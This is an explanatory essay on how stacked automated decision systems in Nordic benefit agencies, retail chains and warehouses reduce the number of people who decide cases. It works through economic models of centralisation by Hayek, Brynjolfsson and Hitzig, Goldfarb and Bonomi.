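# Layered automation and the shrinking number of people who make consequential decisions

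## How stacked automation removes people from decisions

In layered automation, several automated systems work in sequence, each using the output of the one before, so that most cases pass through without a person judging them. Government offices have worked partly in this way for decades. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) dates automated decisions in Sweden to the 1970s and counts 148 million decisions that thirteen agencies made about people and companies in 2019. Software made 121 million of them, about 82%, with no official taking part, and none of that software used artificial intelligence. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps by themselves, extend layered automation to less predictable work. *Governing with agentic AI*, by a working group of officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly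 wealthy countries, describes systems in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries and leaves the individual steps to the software.

### The terms

A consequential decision materially changes someone's income, job, credit, health care, liberty or legal status. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a similar idea in Article 22, which prohibits, in principle, decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a ruling on pension payments as an example of a legal effect and a bank's automatic denial of credit as an example of a similarly significant one. The word "solely" excludes many decisions, because much software only prepares a case for an official. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) therefore uses a wider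 definition that also covers automated processes that inform a human decision or connect to other automated systems.

A decider is a person who can change the outcome of a case, not just someone who handles or signs it. *The looming AI risk*, from the Swiss business school IMD, describes a ProPublica investigation of the American health insurer Cigna, where doctors signed off an algorithm's decisions on claims in batches. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, and one doctor denied more than 60,000 claims in a month. The doctors formally had the power to reverse any of the denials, but it's hard to believe they were deciding anything at that speed.

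Finnish law limits automation in decisions that involve discretion, meaning the freedom to choose between outcomes under the rules. *Adoption decision*, a notice from the Finnish pension insurer Varma, explains that an authority may automate a matter only if nothing in it requires case-specific consideration, or if a person has already considered the parts that do. So a person can decide the one question in a case that needs judgment, and software can finish the rest.

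A layer is an automated stage whose output another stage uses. An exception is a case that a stage cannot settle and passes to another stage or to a person. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) divides accountability into answerability and auditability. Software can be auditable without anyone being answerable if it logs every step but no person has to explain the result.

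### One application, handled twice

A hypothetical applicant for a housing allowance has lost half her working hours. She mistakenly enters her yearly rent in the box for monthly rent.

In an office run by people, a clerk opens an applicant's form, thinks the rent looks absurd, and phones her. Another official checks the file for fraud and finds a gap in her address history, which the clerk's note explains. A claims specialist decides the case, using discretion where the rules allow it, and a colleague signs and posts the notice. If she appeals, an appeals official becomes the fifth person to handle the case and reads the file again. Only the specialist and the appeals official can change the outcome, but the clerk saved the case by phoning the applicant.

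The automated version below is a composite. Its parts come from Nordic agencies, none of which runs the whole chain.

At intake, the applicant files online, as 84% of applicants do at Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, and no one discusses the rent by phone. Kela uses AI to identify the type of each attachment, convert its format and rotate it upright before a specialist sees it.

The next stage is risk scoring, in which software compares the file with patterns its designers associate with fraud or error. Agencies have had difficulty with this stage. Computer Weekly reported that Försäkringskassan, Kela's Swedish counterpart, had stopped using a risk profile and had no current plan to resume it. Kela ran a pilot until autumn 2025 in which AI looked for anomalies and an official would have decided what to do about them. It then dropped the project because the case law was unsettled,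 according to *Yle: Kela lopetti tekoälykokeilun, jolla metsästettiin tukihuijareita* (2026), a summary of the national broadcaster's report in the Finnish newspaper Demokraatti. In the composite, the score flags the applicant's rent as inconsistent with her income, and the system sends her a request for documents.

Kela makes decisions without human input only where it regards the matter as completely indisputable, and it uses no machine learning to make them. These decisions include awarding child benefit, refusing social assistance to people who have not sent in bank statements, and cancelling certain benefits when a recipient does not answer a request for information. They are legally routine, but they have significant consequences for the people affected.

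She receives the notice electronically. In its automated notices, Kela states that no human made the decision and explains how to appeal. In November 2025, Kela announced that it also wants to remove specialists' names from notices of decisions they make and list customer service contact details instead, because staff receive threats. The agency could still trace who decided.

No one is now likely to read her case unless she appeals. Finnish law entitles her to demand a correction free of charge, but she has to act. Kela, for example, can issue a proposed decision on student aid automatically, and the proposal becomes final if the student doesn't ask for a review.

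### Handlers, deciders and rule-setters

Debates about automation often fail to distinguish between the numbers of handlers, deciders, and rule-setters. Handlers work on a case at some point, deciders can change its outcome, and rule-setters choose the rule that every case must meet. The rule-setters are legislators, the officials who write the guidance, and the people who turn the laws and guidance into code.

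Published staff figures usually count the people who handle cases, and that number can hold steady while those people decide less. UA.News' *Kela tracked employee clicks, dozens disciplined or fired*, relaying the Finnish broadcaster Yle, reports that nearly 4,000 specialists process benefit applications at Kela. The figure doesn't show how many of them have room to decide anything. Sweden's employment service introduced a machine-learning system in 2020 to help direct its services to jobseekers. Officials still formally make the decision, but they must give separate reasons to depart from the system's recommendation, according to Kalevi Sorsa -säätiö's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish foundation's summary of research by the think tank Demos Helsinki.

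Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 120 handlers, 70 of whom are deciders, and 8 rule-setters. After it automates the routine cases, it has 30 handlers, 10 of whom are deciders, and the same 8 rule-setters. Far fewer people now interpret the rule-setters' choices before they reach applicants. Before automation, some of the 70 deciders would have read a badly worded line in the guidance generously or asked what it meant. Now that line applies to every routine case as written. Scholars of public administration call this kind of agency a system-level bureaucracy. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, makes the similar point that human oversight often comes at the end of a process whose objectives and trade-offs other people fixed during design.

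It can also be hard to tell from an organisation chart who sets the rules. The Swedish auditors report that agencies regard the ability to translate legislation into machine code as critical to correct decisions, which makes a programmer's reading of a statute part of the rule. Some of this work may happen outside the agency. Kela announced in *PricewaterhouseCoopers Business Services SRL (PwC) selected to implement the reform* (2025) that it had chosen a contractor to implement the reform of its benefit systems, with technology based on Salesforce.

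### The arithmetic of stacking

If an automated layer settles 90% of 10,000 cases, the remaining 1,000 go to people. Adding a second layer that settles 90% of the cases it receives reduces that number to 100, and a third such layer reduces it to 10. In general, if each of *k* layers settles a share *p* of the cases that reach it, people receive 10,000 × (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The example assumes that every layer settles the same share of cases, which is unlikely because the cases left over from one layer tend to be the hard ones. If the layers settle 90%, then 50%, then 20%, people still receive 400 cases, forty times as many as in the example. The example also assumes that the layers settle cases correctly. When a layer gets a case wrong without flagging it as uncertain, the case never reaches a person.

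It also assumes that each layer handles only the cases the previous one could not settle, but every housing application has to pass through all the stages. If each of five such stages clears 90% of cases without help, and problems at one stage are independent of problems at the others, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases get through without a person seeing them. A person sees the other 41% at some point. So the same 90% clearance rate can leave an office with almost no human judgement or quite a lot, depending on how the layers connect.

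A single layer at 90% is realistic. The Finnish tax authority's legal director put the fully automated share of personal tax decisions at just over 90% in *Myndigheterna fattar beslut om dig helt automatiskt*, a 2023 report by Svenska Yle, the Finnish broadcaster's Swedish-language service. Kela's share was only about 20% in February 2026, and it planned to reach about 80%, according to *Clear News* (2026) in Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive, a personal collection of Yle's plain-language bulletins. However, these are overall shares, and they are not evidence that three successive layers would each reach 90%.

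Stacked automation reduces the number of cases that people judge, but it may not reduce the number of people needed to judge them. Norway's welfare agency Nav has automated sick-pay decisions since 2018. Kalevi Sorsa -säätiö reports that a worker there could once process more than a hundred cases a day, and that the number fell below ten once software took the easier ones. At a hundred a day, 10,000 cases would take one worker 100 days. If one layer of automation decided 90% of them, the remaining 1,000, at ten a day, would also take 100 days. These rates are rough, and Nav's automated share may not be 90%, but the example suggests that job losses can't be inferred from the stacking formula alone.

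### Why a chain is different from one automated task

When an agency automates one task, people on either side of it still see what goes in and what comes out. Automating the neighbouring tasks removes those people too, and some of their work was never in a job description. The clerk who rang about the rent, for example, was employed to register forms. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists roles that a human can play in an automated process, including correcting errors and bias, adjusting for the situation, providing resilience, justifying the decision, and protecting the dignity of the person it concerns.

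Firms have an economic reason to remove the people in the middle of a process first. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, each of which a firm can give to a worker or to AI. In the model, a person must verify the output of a lone AI step, but when several AI steps stand in a row, each output feeds straight into the next step and the person verifies only the last. In data science, for example, AI can fetch the data, build the analysis and draft the report, and a human checks the report. Checking costs the same however long the chain is, so the only drawback of adding another step is some loss of reliability. Keeping a person at that step breaks the chain and adds another check to pay for. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person does better, simply because the steps on both sides are already automated.

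Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in current use. AI-executed steps sit next to each other more often than they would by chance, and AI is more likely to perform a given step in workflows where it also performs the neighbouring steps. A language model supplied the order of the steps in one of their two datasets, but the pattern also appears in the other, where practitioners documented the order. Neither dataset shows how this affects the quality of decisions about benefits or credit.

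Removing the people between automated stages can reduce reliability more than expected. Suppose that each of five stages is right 98% of the time, that errors are independent, and that any error spoils the result. About 960 of 10,000 cases then come out wrong, compared with about 490 if people between the stages catch half of the errors. Without those people, each stage treats the previous output as correct. For example, if one stage records an applicant's yearly rent as monthly rent, the next may flag the amount as suspicious, a request may go unanswered, and the last stage may refuse the application, correctly applying its rules to the outputs it received.

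A person at the last stage may not be able to undo this. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal analysis of Article 22, points out that early automated steps can rule out later outcomes even where a human has a say, and that focusing on the final step can obscure the importance of earlier ones. A Dutch court faced this problem in a case about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the court found that merely submitting a risk report on someone significantly affected that person, although the report had no legal effect. The court did not decide whether submitting a report was an automated decision under the GDPR.

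### The concern, and the case against it

The concern about layered automation consists of four claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that nobody answers for outcomes, because so many designers, suppliers and operators contribute to a result that each can blame another. The second is that errors become uniform, because a faulty rule affects every case it covers, whereas a careless official affects only their own files. The third is that people lose the chance to refuse, object, delay or warn, because the process no longer needs their cooperation. The fourth is that power concentrates in whoever sets the rule, because they no longer depend on many others to carry it out.

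No single author seems to have combined the four claims. The claim about answerability draws on an older idea, the problem of many hands, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies to machine learning. The claim about uniform error appears in public auditing. Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), the full Swedish report behind the figures above, names large volumes of wrong decisions from a single design fault as one of the greatest risks of automated decision-making. Much of the rest comes from the economics of organisations and writing on AI risk. The phrase "automation layering" is not clearly established in this literature. Similar wording appears in software operations, as in Rocket Software's *Rethinking DevOps and Automation With a Layered Approach*, where it means connecting the tools that developers use to build and release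 programs.

Defenders of automation argue that seventy people will read the same rule in seventy ways, so an applicant's income may depend on which official handles her case. Discretion lets officials act on prejudice as well as kindness. A coded rule treats like cases alike, anyone with access can inspect it, and a single correction applies to everybody. It is also quick and cheap, which matters to people waiting for rent money. In Yle's *Saako automaatio hoitaa oleskeluluvat, lapsilisät ja verot?*, from January 2020, Kela's director general Outi Antila estimated that a ban on automation would force the agency to find 2,000 more workers, at a cost of around €100 million. Pharmacy customers would no longer get a reimbursement decision at the till in a fraction of a second. Antila was defending a practice whose legal basis Finland's chancellor of justice had just questioned, so her estimate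 deserves some caution, but nobody disputes that manual decisions on this scale would be slow and expensive.

The Swedish audit supports much of this. It found that decisions were faster without higher administrative costs, and that treatment was more equal, partly because every case now goes through the same automatic checks. It could attribute a fall in costs to automation in only one of the three services it examined, parental benefit. It also found that the agencies did far too little to check whether their automated decisions were correct.

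## Why decisions move from many people to a few

Organisations have long had to spread decisions among many people because nobody at the top could know enough to make them all. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the classic version of this argument. Hayek thought that no planning board could ever have the information needed to direct an entire economy. He was answering fellow economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who thought that a board with enough information could do it. Much of the information is what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty or which shop has stock to spare. Some of this knowledge goes out of date within hours, and people use some of it without being able to put it into words.

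When people can't pass on what they know, the decision has to go to the person who has the knowledge. Econlib's *notes on hayeks the use of knowledge in society* quote Hayek's conclusion that planners who work from statistics must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". The notes also mention some economists' claim that central planning in the Soviet Union and similar economies failed worst in agriculture, not manufacturing. That would fit Hayek's argument, since soil and weather vary more from place to place than production lines do.

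The clerk who phoned the housing applicant about her rent was a person on the spot in this sense. But Hayek's argument is about efficiency, and it supports the clerk's role only while she knows something head office doesn't. If software can learn what she knows, the argument is no longer a reason to leave the decision with her.

### Headquarters and two cafés

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine what happens to Hayek's conclusion when AI weakens the obstacles it rests on. They use a standard economic theory of the firm, in which the owner of an asset decides how to use it whenever a contract leaves the matter open, so ownership represents the right to decide.

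The model has a headquarters and two local managers. One example is a café franchise, where the assets are the cafés and their ovens. The parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort, which for a manager might mean learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something and bargain over the proceeds. The contracts are incomplete, meaning the parties can't foresee everything that might happen or write down how much effort each owes. A manager therefore invests only as much effort as her expected share of the proceeds makes worthwhile.

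A manager's share depends on what she adds to the business. The model calculates it with the Shapley value, which is the average of what a party adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the three parties could join. The two managers can't do business with each other without headquarters, so in the half of the orders where a manager joins before headquarters, she adds only what she could produce alone. In a sixth of the orders, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining third she joins last and completes the group.

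Two numbers then decide which form of ownership gives her more reason to invest:

- λ, which is at least 1, measures the gain from coordination. It is the factor by which her investment becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one.
- α, between 0 and 1, measures local autonomy. It is the share of her investment's value in a partnership with headquarters that she could still obtain alone, with her own café.

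Let *v* be the value of a little more investment when she works with headquarters and one café. If she owns her café, the terms that depend on ownership come to *v*/6 + α*v*/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, the first term grows to λ*v*/6 and the second disappears, because a manager without a café produces nothing alone. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

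λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership certainly produces more total surplus above this threshold. If α is 0.2, for example, the threshold is 1.6. Central ownership can still be better below the threshold if headquarters' own investment matters enough.

### What changes when local knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add Hayek's problem to the calculation by giving each manager a second asset, her local knowledge, and assuming that her café is worthless to anyone who lacks it. While that knowledge stays in her head, headquarters gains nothing from owning both cafés, because it can't run either one without the manager who understands it. Central ownership then weakens the managers' incentives without strengthening headquarters' own, so the managers should own the cafés. This is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of incentives.

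AI undermines this result by making local knowledge transferable. Software can now read old paper records and extract rules of thumb from transcripts of skilled people at work. It can also find patterns that no person could find by hand, as in fraud detection. Once headquarters can obtain a manager's café and her knowledge as a bundle, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. American retail chains were already centralising store decisions with much simpler software in the 1980s, so the mechanism doesn't depend on very advanced AI.

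The other obstacle is attention. Even a headquarters that could obtain every fact about every café would struggle to consider them all in time to act. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to *N* managers with one asset each and let headquarters process at most *K* of the *N* assets. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more surplus when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

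When *N* and *K* are both 2, this reduces to the earlier condition. AI raises *K* because models can take in more documents at once, look up relevant facts in large databases and work faster. Suppose a chain has ten cafés and α is 0.2. The bracket then equals about 1.24, and the threshold depends on how many cafés headquarters can follow.

| Cafés headquarters can process (*K*) | Threshold for λ in the model | Threshold if neglected cafés kept their ordinary value |
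|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

At *K* = 2, the condition favours headquarters only if coordination makes investment more than six times as productive. At *K* = 10, with the same cafés and managers, a gain of about a quarter is enough.

Much of that fall comes from the harsh assumption that a manager gets nothing from working with a headquarters that owns her café but has no capacity to process it. The last column of the table relaxes this assumption by letting a neglected café keep the value it would have had without coordination. The threshold still falls as capacity grows, but from 2.2 instead of 6.2, so the direction of the result seems more robust than its size. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give no estimates of λ or α for real firms, so we can't use the model to estimate how many organisations are near the threshold.

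### Who is counted in the surplus

The word "surplus" covers only headquarters and the managers. It excludes harm to a customer who loses a helpful local manager, a town that loses its independent shops or, if the firm handled insurance claims, a claimant whom it wrongly refused. An arrangement can therefore be efficient in this model and still make people outside the firm worse off.

It can also make some of the people inside the firm worse off. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives an example with a wholesaler and a retailer. Revenue is the square root of the product of their efforts, so both must put in effort to sell anything. Each bears a cost equal to half the square of its own effort. At first only the retailer understands local demand, so the two bargain and split the revenue equally. Each holds back because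 half the revenue from any extra effort goes to the other. Each exerts an effort of 1/4 and ends up with 3/32 after costs, for a total of 3/16.

New technology then gives the wholesaler the retailer's knowledge. The wholesaler no longer has to bargain, so it hires the retailer for the most productive amount of work and pays only enough to cover the cost of that work. Both double their effort to 1/2, and the total surplus rises from 3/16 to 1/4. The wholesaler takes all of the surplus, and the retailer has nothing left after costs.

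When their knowledge becomes available elsewhere, people who make decisions may keep their jobs but may lose the bargaining power that came from being necessary.

The model fits public agencies less well, since officials don't own their files or bargain over the proceeds. If it applies at all, it suggests that agencies would resist centralisation even less. A benefits official can't take a stack of applications and set up on her own, so her α is roughly zero. At α = 0, any gain from coordination is enough to favour the centre once her knowledge can move. Something else, such as the law, would have to keep decisions with her.

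Dispersed decisions aren't good for the public by default. Local decision-makers can ignore outsiders as thoroughly as distant ones can. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) points out that prices pass on some local information but don't automatically account for rights, distribution or public goods. Planners have their own problems, including mismeasurement and people who report strategically.

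### What might keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against centralisation. AI may never capture all the relevant knowledge. People still read faces and voices well, and they often cope better with rare cases, for which there is little historical data. In radiology, one of their examples, safety-critical errors matter most in the unusual scans that a system has seldom seen.

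Distance and the need for speed are also reasons to make decisions locally, but the local decision-maker doesn't have to be a person. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act without waiting for instructions. Some trading and military systems need to react within milliseconds, and a trading program located beside an exchange can make its decisions there. A company could spread its decisions over a thousand AI agents and still have almost no people making them.

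Law and preference protect human deciders directly. Legislators can require human oversight or professional licences, and many people would want a judge to pass sentence even if software could do it equally well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect humans and local systems to have an advantage in a shrinking share of the economy, although they allow that local decisions may stay valuable during turbulent periods. Their forecast assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. If AI systems are less capable than that, rare cases could keep many more decisions with people.

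Centralisation also has a drawback even when the technology works. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) describes a trade-off between breadth and freshness, in which a synchronised picture of many sites helps to coordinate them but is older by the time it arrives. A headquarters that waits for figures from all ten cafés acts on older information than the manager who can see the queue.

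Employees also have to hand their knowledge over, and they may not want to. According to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing workplace knowledge through AI, the effort of writing knowledge down for a central store can discourage people from contributing, depending on how much they trust the organisation. It also reports a finding that monitoring meant to develop employees was associated with more knowledge sharing, while monitoring meant to deter them had no significant effect. The retailer in Brynjolfsson and Benzell's example had good reason to keep quiet about local demand. However, software that learns from sales records or recorded calls needs much less cooperation from employees than a database they have to fill in, so reluctance is probably a weaker barrier than it used to be.

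### Knowledge can also move outward

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Avi Goldfarb argues that much of the hard-to-copy knowledge in a real franchise is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work already follows a manual. AI that makes such tacit knowledge transferable could give it to the café owner. She could then forecast demand and manage stock herself, and might stop paying for the franchise.

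Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this argument can hold, but they think that strong interdependence between sites would still favour central decision-making. The disagreement is partly about facts that vary by industry. Restaurants in different parts of the country can operate without coordinating with each other, but a railway has to coordinate its trains across the network.

Goldfarb also expects AI to let individuals do work that used to take a department. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation challenge. He also points to Amazon and Shopify, which supply logistics, payments and analytics to millions of small sellers who still make their own business decisions. This does decentralise one kind of decision, but each platform still sets the terms on which all its sellers trade, so many people can make decisions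 under rules set by very few.

Goldfarb's argument depends on wide access to AI, and he gives some reasons to expect it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Competition between several developers, and rules that permit open models, would help keep access wide. He doesn't claim that the result would be safe or even good, since the same tools could help people mount cyberattacks or spread misinformation.

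Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted a billion-dollar company with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as an example of centralisation, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally illustrate decentralisation. A thousand such companies competing with a few giants would spread economic power more widely, but in each of them one person would make decisions that hundreds might once have shared.

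Goldfarb's reply is strongest where AI lets people leave an organisation and work independently, and much weaker where an organisation holds the recognised authority to decide. For example, a good chatbot can help someone write a better appeal for a housing allowance, but the organisation still decides whether to grant it.

### Routine cases and exceptions

Older work on hierarchies helps explain which decisions people keep. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) starts from the difficulty of matching a problem with someone who knows how to solve it. Experts would waste time looking at every problem, so production workers learn to handle the common ones and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers. Layered automation has the same structure, except that software takes over the routine work and sometimes the next level up.

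*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to a model in which people differ in how much they know. A person solves a problem if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty, and asking someone else for help takes time. Firms can use computing power to create as many AI agents as they can pay for, all with the same level of knowledge.

The effect on people depends on the agents' level of knowledge. If it is about the same as that of the workers who used to do routine tasks, some of those workers move up to solving exceptions. If it matches that of the former experts, some experts move down to routine work. So in this model, not every advance in automation leaves fewer people with something to decide. Limited AI can increase the share of people who handle difficult cases, while more capable AI reduces it.

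Who benefits most from AI agents also depends on how autonomous the agents are. Agents that can only advise mainly benefit the people who know least, because the agents help with hard problems without competing for routine work. Agents that can also do the work themselves mainly benefit those who know most, but they lead to higher total output. A regulator who limits AI to advising people would therefore reduce inequality but also lower output.

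Some anecdotal evidence supports Ide and Talamàs. In a 2022 survey, lawyers who handle mergers reported that automating document review let junior colleagues spend more time on clients and legal analysis. In investment banking, Beane and Anthony found that junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved them. If people learn to handle exceptions partly by watching others do it, this distance could reduce the supply of future experts.

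### What work teaches voters

The models so far measure an organisation by its output and who receives the proceeds. Bonomi (2026), in *The Division of Understanding*, adds that people use some of what they learn at work when they vote, an effect that no firm has a reason to count. If automation changes people's jobs, it may also change how well the electorate can judge public policy.

His main example is a port. A customs specialist knows inspection procedures, and a terminal operator knows how to load and unload ships. Someone else has to work out how inspections, berth space and inland transport fit together, because a delay at customs can hold up both a berth and a train. Giving this coordinating work to a small group is efficient because everyone else can concentrate on a narrower job.

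Now suppose the government proposes to expand the port. The customs specialist may be the best judge of a new inspection rule, but the coordinator is better placed than she is to judge whether the expansion would work, because that depends on connections she has never had to think about.

Bonomi models this by giving every worker the same total amount of knowledge to divide among fields. A worker's understanding of an issue depends on the field in which she knows least relative to what the issue requires, so expertise in one field can't compensate for ignorance of another. Understanding also falls as an issue involves more fields, because knowledge from different fields is hard to combine. If an issue requires equal knowledge of customs and transport, pure specialists in either field score zero, while a coordinator who knows half as much about each field scores above zero. On issues that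 involve only one field, coordinators have no advantage on average, because a specialist in that field knows more than they do and the other specialists know less.

The efficient organisation in this model is a hierarchy with few generalists. One of Bonomi's examples has three equally important fields. A unit of work takes 1 unit of labour if it draws on one field, 1.5 if it draws on two and 2 if it draws on all three. The firm then needs 48% of its workers to know one field, 36% to know two and 16% to know all three.

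The link to government runs through elections. Two candidates choose how much effort to put into designing good policy, and voters judge the results with some error. The less voters understand, the less their votes respond to quality, and so the less effort the candidates make. With one convenient form for the cost of effort, the public services that people actually receive equal

*Y* × *B*^ε,

where *Y* is the economy's output, *B* is the average voter's understanding, and ε, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the quality of policy responds to understanding.

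A worker's wage reflects only what her knowledge adds to output. Her broader understanding also slightly improves government for everybody, but firms have no reason to pay her for that, and her one vote has too little effect to justify accepting a lower wage for a broader job. Because this benefit is unpriced, which economists call an externality, competition can produce jobs that are too narrow for workers' collective good as voters.

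### Which jobs the software takes

In Bonomi's model, AI can raise or lower public understanding depending on where firms use it. If AI does the work of ten of every hundred workers, whom he divides into groups of 48, 36 and 16, and those ten find jobs in the remaining kinds of work, output rises by about 11% in both cases below.

If AI replaces ten specialists, the share of people who know all three fields rises from 16% to about 18%. If it replaces ten of those who know all three fields, their share falls to under 7%. If every policy issue needs all three fields, an extreme assumption, average understanding rises by 11% in the first case and falls by 58% in the second. With a fall that large, public services get worse despite the extra output if ε is greater than about 0.12. Bonomi assumes a range for ε rather than estimating it, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism and is not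 a forecast.

Firms won't necessarily choose the better use of AI. If automating coordination saves as much labour as automating specialist work, a firm has no reason to prefer either. If automating coordination saves even slightly more, the firm puts all of its AI capacity there. The firm then gains very little, but the loss of understanding is about as large as it would have been with no gain. Bonomi proves that when the difference in savings is small enough, using the AI on specialist work would have left people better off overall.

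In the model by Demirer and colleagues described earlier, firms remove the people who stand between automated steps, and some of those people do coordinating work in Bonomi's sense. The clerk who connected an odd rent figure with a possible mistake on the form is a small example. But the person who checks the end of a long automated chain may need to understand more of the process than any of the people the chain replaced. This is an advantage only if she has enough time and authority in her job to learn how the stages fit together.

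The evidence for the mechanism is still limited. Bonomi reports descriptive results from two surveys. In LISS, a Dutch panel, he compared each person's answers to different questions about parental leave and family policy. People did better on questions closer to their occupational knowledge. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness was associated with 1.63 percentage points more correct answers, against an average of 49%. In the European Central Bank's survey of consumer expectations, people who supervised a team or contributed to strategy knew more about inflation and the bank's role. Each of these duties was associated with 2.57 percentage points more correct answers, or 1.30 points when he compared the same person in different years.

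These differences are small, and Bonomi doesn't present them as causal. People who follow economic news may be more likely to get supervisory jobs. The surveys don't test whether better-informed workers make politicians try harder, or whether automation has changed what anyone knows. The model also omits other ways of learning about policy, such as school and newspapers, and Bonomi leaves open whether education and public information could make up for narrower jobs.

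### When policy redistributes

Bonomi's model, as described so far, assumes that everyone benefits equally from better policy. Under this assumption and some symmetry conditions, the most efficient way to improve average understanding is to give more people broad responsibilities. At the port, that would mean keeping some work in port-wide positions even though specialists could do it with less labour.

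The answer changes when politicians can choose who benefits. A port expansion also involves access roads, permits and contracts, which go to particular groups. Well-informed voters respond more strongly to what candidates offer, so candidates direct more of these benefits to them. Unequal understanding is then a problem in itself, and raising the average may do less good than helping those who understand least. Cross-training can be the better remedy. The customs specialist keeps her narrow job but learns something about berths and trains, which makes her somewhat less productive.

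Bonomi finds that giving more political weight to people who already understand the system improves policy but also lets them attract more spending. Let *f* be the share of public services whose beneficiaries politicians can choose. If *f* is greater than ε, the best arrangement gives better-informed groups less formal authority per person than others. In that case, informed groups also have a reason to keep their knowledge to themselves, because even if they could share a reliable analysis at no cost, they would lose more in targeted spending than they gained from better government.

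Bonomi works out the effects of AI only for policies that benefit everyone equally, but his formula for targeted spending suggests what would happen to the coordinators who remained after firms had automated most of the others. Each group receives targeted spending per person in proportion to its understanding divided by the average. As the average falls, the remaining coordinators' understanding becomes higher relative to it. Because ε is below 1, each of them would receive more targeted spending even though the overall quality of policy had declined.

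## Factories, warehouses, shops and middle management

Retail chains took decisions away from shop managers decades before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to the situation at hand. The system used live forecasts of customer traffic to tell each store when to mix dough, when to bake, which varieties to emphasise, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote the company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, who said the store manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

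Walmart centralised its stocking decisions. From 1987, a private satellite network connected every store to headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could see each item's sales as they happened. By 1991 the company had added Retail Link, which generated each store's replenishment orders automatically and gave suppliers the same live data. Category managers at headquarters decided which items each store would carry and in what quantities.

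At Walmart, people still chose the goods, but a few of them chose for every store. At Mrs. Fields, headquarters set rules for even the hourly decisions. Store managers in both chains kept their jobs but lost much of their power to decide. This is what the theory of centralisation in the previous section would predict once headquarters had the same information as store managers.

### From the forecast to the warning letter

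A modern warehouse can automate a longer chain of decisions. The following example uses invented numbers and links six programs that a firm might also use separately.

The first program forecasts demand. A manager used to do this from last year's figures and what she heard locally, and she could adjust for a road closure or a big football match if she knew about it. The program predicts orders for 9,600 items on Friday, but it doesn't account for a local festival, and customers order 12,000.

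The second program turns the forecast into a production plan, which sets what the site will make or pack, in what order and on which machines. The program plans for 9,600 items, whereas the production manager who once drew up the plan could leave slack for a machine that sounded wrong or hold back a batch he had doubts about.

The scheduling program then calls in 12 people to meet the forecast, since each can pick 100 items an hour for eight hours. A shift supervisor who distrusted the forecast could have called in 15. She also knew who couldn't start until after the school run and which two people should never work together.

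On Friday, the task-assignment program divides the real orders equally, so each worker gets 1,000 items. A team leader could have given lighter work to someone with a sore back, or told everyone the last 2,400 items would have to wait until Saturday.

The fifth program calculates each person's performance score by dividing the items they picked by the items they received. Everyone who worked at the normal pace picked 800 out of 1,000 items and scored 80%. A supervisor writing the appraisal would have known that the shift was short-staffed, or that one worker had lost an hour to a broken scanner.

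The last program sends a warning to anyone who scores below 90%, so all 12 workers get one. A supervisor could have spoken to them privately or ignored the low scores. With no supervisor involved, a bad forecast leads to 12 disciplinary records, and anyone who reads them later will think the workers were slow.

Supervisors didn't always use this freedom kindly. They could excuse lateness only for their friends, or give the worst shifts to workers who had complained. The automated chain removes this favouritism and retaliation, but it also removes the person most likely to notice that the forecast was wrong.

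### What managers told the OECD

"Algorithmic management" is the OECD's term for using software to do some or all of a manager's tasks. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, and says the results are the first representative data of this kind from several countries. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) presents the full study, and the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises it.

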